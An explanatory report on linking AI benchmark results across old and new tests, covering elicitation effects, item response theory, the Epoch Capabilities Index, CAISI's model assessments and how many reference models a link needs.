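Testing an older model with later techniques is the most direct way to find out how much past evaluators missed. Few studies were designed to do this, but several from 2025 and 2026 include the necessary runs.

Older models can score much higher with better elicitation. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. A reader who compared the lower figure with a newer model's well-elicited score would mistake the 29-point difference for progress between models.

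*AgentSynth* (2025) comes closer to the full two-by-two comparison. It tested four OpenAI models on computer tasks, first without a scaffold and then with Agent S3, a recent scaffold that adds planning and checks intermediate steps. With Agent S3, the success rates of the two older, weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, roughly doubled on the easiest level. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 still had the highest scores when all four models used the scaffold. Doubling is an imperfect measure of how much a scaffold helps, because a model that already solves more than half of the tasks can't double its score.

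McFadyen and colleagues' experiment also counts as a re-test, since it gave Opus 4 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, the much larger token budgets of 2026. On FrontierMath, the newer models could use those budgets for longer. A scaffold that plans for a model can make up for something an older model lacks, while a large budget is of little use to a model that gets stuck early. Scaffolds and budgets may therefore distort trends in opposite directions. If evaluators change both at once, the two effects could partly cancel in the average and hide how differently individual models responded.

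More capable models can now do some of the elicitation themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models build harnesses (the prompts and software around a model) for weaker ones. The paper concludes that a strong builder can partly make up for what the weaker model lacks by making the task easier. Part of the gain comes from regular patterns that the builder finds in the test questions and writes into the harness. The paper treats finding and using these patterns as a legitimate skill of the builder. But it makes an older model's higher score harder to interpret, because the score partly reflects the ability of the newer model that built the harness.

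## Putting old and new tests on one scale

After evaluators run older models on a new benchmark, they still need a rule for converting its results to the old scale. Exam boards face the same problem whenever they replace one exam with another.

### Shared test-takers and shared questions

An exam board can put two exams on one scale by having the same people take both. If they average 60% on the old exam and 50% on the new one, the new exam is harder. Alternatively, the board can give each exam to a different group and include some of the same questions in both. It uses the shared questions to estimate how much the groups differ in ability, and attributes the rest of the difference in scores to the difficulty of the exams.

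Exam boards often link two tests by putting some of the same questions on both, because people who take both tests get tired and learn from the first. A model with fixed weights doesn't tire or learn between tests, so AI evaluators can give both tests to the same models far more freely.

Shared questions are riskier in AI because they work only if they stay equally hard, and contamination can make public questions easier for newer models. The newer models then look stronger than they are, so evaluators also overestimate the difficulty of the new questions those models get wrong. Private questions are safer. Costa's designed anchor panels could use either shared models or shared questions, with an analysis that allows for error in both sets of results.

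No design helps much if the tests measure different things. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but treats the result as a stress test of linking because MMLU-Pro has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning. A conversion rule fitted to those six models might predict a similar model's score well but fail for one that recalls facts well and reasons poorly.

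*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) shows how shared models can repair a broken series. Its analysis required a continuous record of model quality from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an index. That index has had three named versions since 2024, and the company has re-based it at least five more times without changing the name. After a re-basing, a model's new score was typically 56% to 88% of its old one.

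The paper therefore used the separate benchmark results and treated each benchmark, under each version of the company's method, as its own test item. It inferred a new version whenever more than half of the models with scores from two dates had changed score and the median change was at least one percentage point. Models with results from several periods link the items. The May 2024 release of GPT-4o, for example, has scores on 17 items that span 2024 to 2026. The scale assumes that a model's ability doesn't change, so when a model's weights were updated under the same name, the paper counted each update as a separate model.

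### The one-parameter and two-parameter models

Item response theory provides the usual equations for such links. In the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from METR's formula. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and an 88% chance if the question is two units easier.

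The two-parameter model adds a slope $a_j$ for each question:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - \delta_j)\big)$$

The slope, which psychometricians call discrimination, measures how sharply a question separates weaker from stronger models. If a model's ability rises from one unit below a question's difficulty to one unit above it, a slope of 2 means its chance of answering correctly rises from 12% to 88%, while a slope of 0.5 means it rises only from 38% to 62%. When every model answers the same questions, the one-parameter model ranks them by the number of correct answers. The two-parameter model gives more weight to questions with steeper slopes.

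Neither equation determines where zero falls on the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted probability stays the same. The two-parameter model doesn't determine the size of a unit either, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero and, in the two-parameter model, a unit. Celsius's temperature scale set both using the freezing and boiling points of water. In the one-parameter model, fixing every slope at 1 already sets the unit.

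Difficulty estimates for single questions, like those published for HELM, also make shorter re-tests possible. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Kipnis and colleagues cut six benchmarks from a total of 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number.

### A worked example

Suppose an old scale puts model A at 1 and model B at 3. On a new test, A scores 20% and B scores 50%. For simplicity, the example treats the whole test as one item with difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$.

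The log-odds of 20% are about −1.39 and those of 50% are 0, so the two-parameter model gives two equations:

$$-1.39 = \alpha(1 - D), \qquad 0 = \alpha(3 - D)$$

The second equation gives a difficulty of 3 for the test, and the first then gives a slope of about 0.69. These two values put the new test on the old scale. If model C has never taken the old test but scores 80% on the new one, its log-odds are 1.39 and its ability is $3 + 1.39/0.69$, or about 5.

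With the one-parameter model, the slope is 1 and each shared model gives its own estimate of the difficulty. A's result implies 2.4 and B's implies 3. Averaging them puts C at about 4.1 instead of 5. The gap between the two estimates suggests that the slope may be wrong or the scores noisy. If the evaluators had re-tested only B, they would have put C at 4.4, with no second estimate to check it against.

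The two-parameter answer is also sensitive to small changes in scores. If B had scored 55% instead of 50%, C's estimated position would have been about 4.5. C is more capable than both shared models, so estimating its position requires extending the fitted curve beyond them, and a small error in the slope has a larger effect the farther the curve is extended.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the formula as:

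$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

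| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

By the same formula, a model with an ECI of 130 should score about 23% on WeirdML and 4% on ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI score is so close to zero that the test can hardly distinguish such a model from a much weaker one.

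Epoch AI sets the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns that a single score means nothing on its own, although differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using an AI model's release date, developer or training compute. Álvarez and Barry moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. The Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, and Epoch reports the average and a 90% interval. An AI model needs at least four normalized benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to receive an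 ECI.

The two pinned models now have no margin of error because their scores are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI's May 2026 figures, by contrast, gave GPT-5 a score of exactly 150 but an interval from 146 to 158.

As of June 2026, Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks. Some scores come from its own runs, which use consistent settings and cover many of the same models. Others come from independent leaderboards, the benchmarks' creators and, especially for older tests, model developers' own reports. The older tests matter because they connect early models to later ones through a chain of benchmarks. The chain is needed because GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on FrontierMath, while two strong recent models would both score near the maximum on a commonsense test from 2019.

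### What the Rosetta Stone paper validated

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They used least squares to fit the same formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They set the scale using one benchmark instead of two models, giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

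Ho and colleagues' best external check used METR's time horizons, which they had not used to estimate capability. They fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with a METR result, and kept the rest for validation. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.85). Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

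This is good evidence that the index ranks models roughly correctly, but weaker evidence about the exact distances between them, because almost any two measures of ability that rise over time will correlate across models from several years.

Ho and colleagues also checked how well the fitted numbers reproduce the scores used to fit them. The average $R^2$ was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less certain and probably too high, since few models have done well on them yet. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median rate of progress at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 in the main analysis. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.

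The method worked less well for detecting a sudden acceleration in AI progress, one of its intended uses. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations without an acceleration.

The main analysis leaves out models from before 2023 because few of them have scores on enough overlapping benchmarks, although the formula allows them. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 earlier scores, the estimated rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. With these scores included, the estimated improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was also considerably larger than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, contrary to many users' impressions. They suggest that people may have noticed the later improvement less because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but also that the sparse early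 data may be misleading.

### What stitched scores lose

Like any record stitched together from existing scores, the ECI takes few resources to build but mixes testing protocols, so $C_m$ partly reflects how people tested the model. Where a model had several scores from different settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest. A model that many people have tried hard to get good results from may therefore look more capable than an equally capable model that few have tested.

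Taking the highest score also hides the method effect, because the record no longer shows what the same model scored under another protocol.

Developers' reports add another bias because a company may publish only its best results. Results from Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they are published whatever the outcome. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of tuning or selective reporting by comparing benchmarks that at least one leading company had reported with benchmarks that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size. Epoch AI still mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate the lead of closed models.

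Fitting averages instead of individual answers can also give a benchmark too much weight. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would count it twice, although the models had answered no additional questions. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) therefore gives less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions closely resemble one another. It also accepts only scores with documented sources and settings, so readers can see how the settings differ.

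Finally, a score on a stitched scale can change even if nobody re-tests the model. Epoch fits all the data together, so a new benchmark result for one model can slightly change another model's ECI. Someone who compares ECIs published at different dates may mistake such a shift for a real change.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI avoids many of these problems by running the tests itself. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) fitted the one-parameter model to results on individual tasks from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, choosing that version because it was simple and predicted results well. It gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to the benchmarks within each domain.

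For tasks that required tools, every model used ReAct. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens on two of the benchmarks and 500,000 on a third. The weighted count includes all of the model's output but only a small fraction of its input. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup.

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But DeepSeek conceded a lag of about three to six months in its technical report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

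Analysts express such gaps in months partly because each index has its own units. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put V4 Pro at 52 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60, while CAISI put them at 800 and 1,260. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

The main criticism, from Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, is that three benchmarks produced most of the gap. CAISI's own figures support this.

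| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
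| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the last six benchmarks but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on each of the first three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2). CAISI weights domains equally, so these three carry half of the total weight among the nine benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the fitted model to estimate the rest. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, and CAISI averaged ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the public leaderboard.

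The gap may still be real. All three models scored above 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests could reveal little difference between them. The three benchmarks that most affect the result are the ones that still separate the models well. CAISI also chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad. But because the lag depends so heavily on three benchmarks, it could change considerably if CAISI replaced one of them.

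Brand and Lambert also object to the simple scaffold. They want evaluators to test each model in the coding software that suits it best, with prompts written for that model. They think the standard setups understate what AI can do, and mention as evidence that Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, had switched programming languages with a million changed lines. METR's scaffold test found no large advantage for coding software matched to the model, but it covered only two closed models. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

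### Other estimates and CAISI's later assessments

Brand and Lambert cite the ECI, on which the gap between open and closed models had mostly stayed between three and seven months since early 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the same index to compare the best open models of January to May 2026 with earlier closed ones.

Epoch used a generous rule for deciding when an open model had caught up. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index, and counted the model as caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the model's best estimate to be higher would have given a lag of six months, so the choice of rule accounts for up to half of the difference between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight.

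The choice of tests probably explains some of the rest. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that public ones underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private testers may run open models through companies that serve them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. This can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI served the model itself.

AISI's separate estimate for cybersecurity falls in between. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a later open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind the leading closed models on 70 narrow tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity scale.

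CAISI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Brand and Lambert, but it changed some of its methods in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). It dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. That is a step towards tailoring the setup to the model, though CAISI kept ReAct and the same token budgets. GLM-5.2 came out level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

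Six of the 15 benchmarks behind the July scale were older tests that CAISI no longer reported separately, such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Keeping them in the fit lets the scale use results from models that took only the old tests. This works as long as enough other models took both old and new tests.

Evaluators can also place a model on the scale using a single test. When UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* in July 2026, they had only ExploitBench's 41 tasks for placing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the cybersecurity scale. They gave it a wider margin of error than the other models. That margin accounts for luck on those tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at kinds of cybersecurity work that ExploitBench doesn't include.

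In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its method. In the July assessment, it added that its trend lines use only models that set a national record and start with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, also published a more general statistical report. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a related family of statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in scores.

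### The break in the Hugging Face leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran a widely used leaderboard that averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. In June 2024 it replaced all six with harder ones. For instance, MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU, and a set of competition mathematics problems replaced a set of school problems.

The scoring changed at the same time. The first version averaged raw percentages, while the second subtracted what a model would get by guessing. If $s$ is the raw score and $g$ the score from random guessing, the adjusted score is:

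$$s' = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

A model that guessed every answer would score 25% on MMLU in the first version, because each question has four options, but zero on MMLU-Pro in the second version. A reader who joined the two series of averages would see the best scores fall sharply in June 2024, although no model had become worse.

The leaderboards had models in common, but each average mixes six benchmarks with different difficulties and slopes, so a rule that converts one average into the other would work only for models with a similar mix of strengths. Some models might also have trained on questions from the old tests. Their scores would fall further than those of other models, and evaluators who used them as anchors would overestimate the difficulty of the new tests. Evaluators would get a better link by using scores from the 12 separate benchmarks, removing the effect of guessing from both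 versions, and leaving out models with signs of contamination.

### One number for several abilities

All these scales summarize a model's ability as a single number, but models are better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, but some did worse on SWE-Bench Verified. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis in which Burnham found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

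The result of linking can depend on which models serve as anchors. Suppose evaluators use only Claude models to place a new coding test on a general scale, and Claude models do unusually well on that test for their general ability. The test will then look easier than it is for other models, and a Gemini model that takes only the new test will score too low on the scale. With Gemini models as anchors, the error would go the other way. Adding more Claude models would not help, because they would all share the bias.

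The simplest remedy is a separate scale for each domain. Epoch publishes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. CAISI also fits a separate cybersecurity scale, on which GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind, compared with about six months overall. Each separate scale has less data, however. Epoch requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a domain, which some models with a general ECI don't have.

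*Balance of Benchmarks* keeps one general scale but can add a correction where a model does better or worse on certain tasks than the scale predicts. Multidimensional item response theory goes further and gives each model several abilities:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\theta_{ik} - d_j\Big)$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is model $i$'s level of skill $k$, $a_{jk}$ is how much question $j$ depends on that skill, and $d_j$ sets how hard the question is overall. Two models can then rank in a different order on different tests, which a one-dimensional scale can't represent. This version assumes that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, which may not hold for tasks that need both.

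With more dimensions, the analyst also has to fix a zero and a unit for every skill and decide what the skills are, because "coding" and "vision" may fit the scores no better than "general ability" and "coding minus vision". If many scores are missing, quite different sets of skills may fit almost equally well. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that standard item response and factor models suit tables with few gaps, while sparse tables need methods that explicitly handle missing results. Ho and colleagues leave a multidimensional version of their index to future work. Running even a modest set of older models from several companies on every benchmark, old and new, would give such a version some complete rows of scores.

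## How many older models a link needs, and which ones

How many older models evaluators should re-test depends on how precise the link must be and how well they choose the models. Costa examined two links, one with seven shared models and one with six, and calculated how large a distortion could have gone undetected in each.

### What the slope of a link means

Costa fitted a straight line to the shared models' results on the old and new tests:

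$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is the chosen scale, such as log-odds, $\alpha$ is a constant shift, $\beta$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ is each model's distance from the line. If the slope is 1, evaluators can convert old results by adding $\alpha$ on that scale. The new test widens the gaps between models if the slope is above 1 and narrows them if it is below 1. METR's March 2026 correction, for instance, narrowed the gaps between strong and weak models' time horizons.

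The first link connects METR's Time Horizon 1.0 to version 1.1, which has more tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the slope for the seven models was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A slope of 1 would have meant that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor.

This changes the apparent speed of progress. If horizons double every 6 months on the old version, they double about every 5 months (6/1.206) on the new one. Over two years, a 16-fold increase becomes a 28-fold increase for the same models. The ends of the confidence interval give doubling times of 5.9 and 4.3 months, so the revision may have barely affected the trend or made it almost 40% steeper. The result doesn't depend on any one model, since the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa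 left out each model in turn.

The second link connects MMLU to MMLU-Pro through six models. Its slope depends heavily on the scale.

| Scale for both tests | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (like log-odds, but based on the normal distribution) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

MMLU-Pro seems to widen the gaps between models by almost a third in percentage points, but to leave them about the same on the log-odds scale. One likely reason is that strong models' percentages have little room left to rise on MMLU. Costa considers log-odds and probit natural choices for scores that can't go below 0% or above 100%, but this doesn't prove that either is correct. Evaluators should therefore choose the scale before they see the slopes, so that they can't pick whichever one makes the new test look most like the old one.

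### What six or seven models can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Both of Costa's links reach that level only if the true slope differs from 1 by at least about 0.25. A test would usually fail to distinguish a true slope of 1.1 from a slope of 1.

If the true slope of the METR link is 1.206, a study of this size would detect the difference from 1 about 63% of the time. For the MMLU link on the log-odds scale, the chance of detecting a difference is 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate when the slope is exactly 1. The MMLU slope of 0.976 (confidence interval 0.793 to 1.159) is therefore poor evidence that the two tests are equally spaced.

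To detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%, Costa estimates that evaluators would need about 31 shared models for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link. The projection assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level. It also assumes that additional models would lie about as far from the line as the present ones, and that their old scores would be equally spread out. Costa presents the numbers as illustrations for these two cases, and evaluators can improve on them by choosing models with a wider spread of scores. The standard error of the slope is roughly

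$$\text{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical distance from the line, $s$ is the standard deviation of the old scores and $n$ is the number of shared models. Doubling the spread reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of models. With twice the spread, about 10 models would do the work of 31 in the METR link, as long as the relationship stayed straight over the wider range.

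Costa used ordinary regression, which treats the old scores as exact. Random error in those scores flattens the fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper. Exam specialists often avoid this by setting the slope to the standard deviation of the shared test-takers' results on the new test divided by that on the old test. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide to software for the Rasch model, recommends this method because both sets of results contain error.

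For the METR link, the choice makes little difference. Costa's figures imply a correlation of about 0.99 between the two versions, so the ratio method would give a slope of about 1.22. If the errors in the two versions were independent, the true slope would be at most about 2% steeper than the fitted one.

But the errors probably aren't independent. METR (2026) reports that the confidence intervals for its horizons often extend a factor of two in both directions, mainly because of its limited selection of tasks. Tasks that appear in both versions can raise the same model's horizon in both. The models may then lie close to the line even if their horizons would look quite different on another set of tasks.

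### Correct rankings with the wrong spacing

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows why it isn't enough to check that a link keeps models in the same order, as evaluators sometimes do. The paper estimates how fast the price of AI services fell for a given level of capability. To measure capability, Zhu fitted a two-parameter model to 4,605 scores from 782 AI models, with ten benchmarks as anchors between earlier and later models. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from each side of 1 July 2024 and had to still distinguish between the newer models.

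Zhu then tested whether the anchors behaved the same way for models released in different years. Six of the nine anchors this test could cover behaved differently. Contamination is a possible cause, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

When Zhu removed the six suspect anchors, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the estimated fall in prices was considerably slower under two of the three ways of handling error in the capability estimates.

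| Treatment of error | Yearly fall, all anchors | Yearly fall, six removed | Reduction in log rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Plausible values, which use many random draws for each model | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

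The rates are falls in the natural logarithm of the price, with the equivalent percentages in brackets. Under the third treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the data can't establish that the anchors made any difference. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right for these data, but plausible values tend to weaken the measured relationship between price and capability.

A rate can change while the ranking stays the same, because a rate depends on the distances between models' scores. Suppose three models score 0, 1 and 4 on one scale and 0, 3 and 4 on another. Both scales put the models in the same order, but most of the progress comes between the second and third models on the first scale, and between the first and second models on the other. In Zhu's data, removing the anchors roughly halved the price difference associated with a given difference in capability, but barely changed the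 measured gain in capability over the period.

Zhu's anchors are benchmarks, not models, but the same danger applies to a reference panel. Evaluators measuring how fast AI is improving should leave out anchors one at a time, or in suspicious groups, and recalculate the trend as well as the ranking. A large change would show that the trend depends on those anchors, but not that the new figure is better, since the omitted anchors may have been sound.

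Zhu's audit also gives a reason to re-test older models more thoroughly. The typical standard error of a capability estimate was 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026. Companies and leaderboards test the leading models on more benchmarks, so the estimates are often least certain for the older models that could link past and present tests.

### Which models to choose

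A panel should cover the old test's range of scores, including the middle. Models from only the two ends can determine the slope of a straight line precisely, but they can't show whether the true relationship is curved. Winsteps recommends at least five shared test-takers, spread across the range of ability. When Epoch AI compared benchmark rankings, it kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others.

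Results from only five older models may not hold for others. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compares rankings from two chatbot tests, LMSys Arena and MT-Bench. The rank correlation ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included. Agreement was also lower among models with neighbouring ranks, and different benchmarks almost never had the same top three models. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence that a link can separate the best models from each other.

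Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten models, chosen at random from a variety of sizes, architectures and training methods. Random choice prevents evaluators from picking models that happen to fit the line. But a random sample may contain many models with similar scores, which makes the slope less precise. Evaluators could largely avoid both problems by dividing the range of old scores into bands and choosing models at random within each band.

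The panel also needs models from several developers, with more than one level of ability from each. In HELM's re-test of MMLU, closed models lost points and most open ones didn't. If a panel's strong models were all closed and its weak ones all open, a difference like that would look like a slope below 1, and evaluators would apply the correction to strong open models that didn't need it. They can tell whether the difference comes from ability or from whether a model is open or closed only if the panel includes weaker closed models and stronger open ones.

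Adding models from the same developer helps less than adding independent ones. Suppose half of the variance in models' distances from the line comes from something that all of one developer's models share. Seven models from that developer would then be worth fewer than two independent ones for estimating a constant shift.

Models that score close to 0% or 100% make poor anchors. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 50% to 51% raises the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises them by 0.70. One lucky success therefore counts about 17 times as much at 98% as at 50%. A model that gets every task right has infinite log-odds, so evaluators know only that its ability is above what the test can measure. One possible cut-off is the 10% to 90% range that Epoch AI uses for its index.

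This rule limits the range of ability the panel can cover. When a harder test replaces a saturated one, weak models may score near zero on the new test and strong models near the maximum on the old one, so only the models in between are useful on both. Evaluators should therefore introduce a harder test before the old one is saturated, while many models still score in the useful range of both.

### Simpler methods for small panels

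Item response theory can make better use of a few models, but it can also produce estimates that look precise when there is too little data. If seven models each attempt a question once, the number of correct answers can only range from zero to seven. Under the Rasch model, thousands of questions would share at most six finite difficulty estimates, because questions that all or none of the models answer correctly have no finite estimate.

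*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods under three common IRT models, using 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The methods that exam boards traditionally use could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

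Exam boards usually have many test-takers and fewer questions, while AI benchmarks often have few models and thousands of questions. AI models' abilities can also cluster, for example with small open models at the bottom and leading closed ones at the top. Abilities in a reference panel chosen for a deliberate spread won't follow a normal distribution either. These differences matter less if evaluators use question difficulties already estimated from a larger set of models, such as those published for HELM. For a new test without such estimates, linking total scores is safer than estimating every question's difficulty separately.

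Research on school exams also favours simple methods when samples are small. *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real exams, with between 50 and 2,000 candidates for each version. For samples of up to 100, one of the best methods was based on a form of the Rasch model. Treating raw scores on both versions as equivalent was consistently worse than at least one other method. The study used shared questions and different candidates, so its results don't carry over directly to a reference panel. Even its smallest samples were seven times as large as the sample in Costa's METR link.

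METR found a similar advantage for simplicity in its success-rate curves. When it used one slope for all AI models instead of estimating a separate slope for each, it got the best predictions of any version it tried on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Separate slopes can describe real differences between models, but here the noise they added outweighed that benefit.

When a link has only a few shared models, the simplest choice is to fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the shift. But in the METR link, doing so would hide a change of about a fifth in the rate of progress. A reasonable compromise is to move the fitted slope part of the way towards 1, moving it further when there are fewer shared models, and to report how the trend changes under a slope of 1 and under the fitted slope.

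### How many runs each model needs

The same model with the same settings can get noticeably different scores from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. They ran each setup ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup.

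Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes its word choices less random, doesn't remove the need for repeated runs, because scores still varied at that setting. This change of method also affected two models very differently. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds, while Devstral-2's stayed at about 64%.

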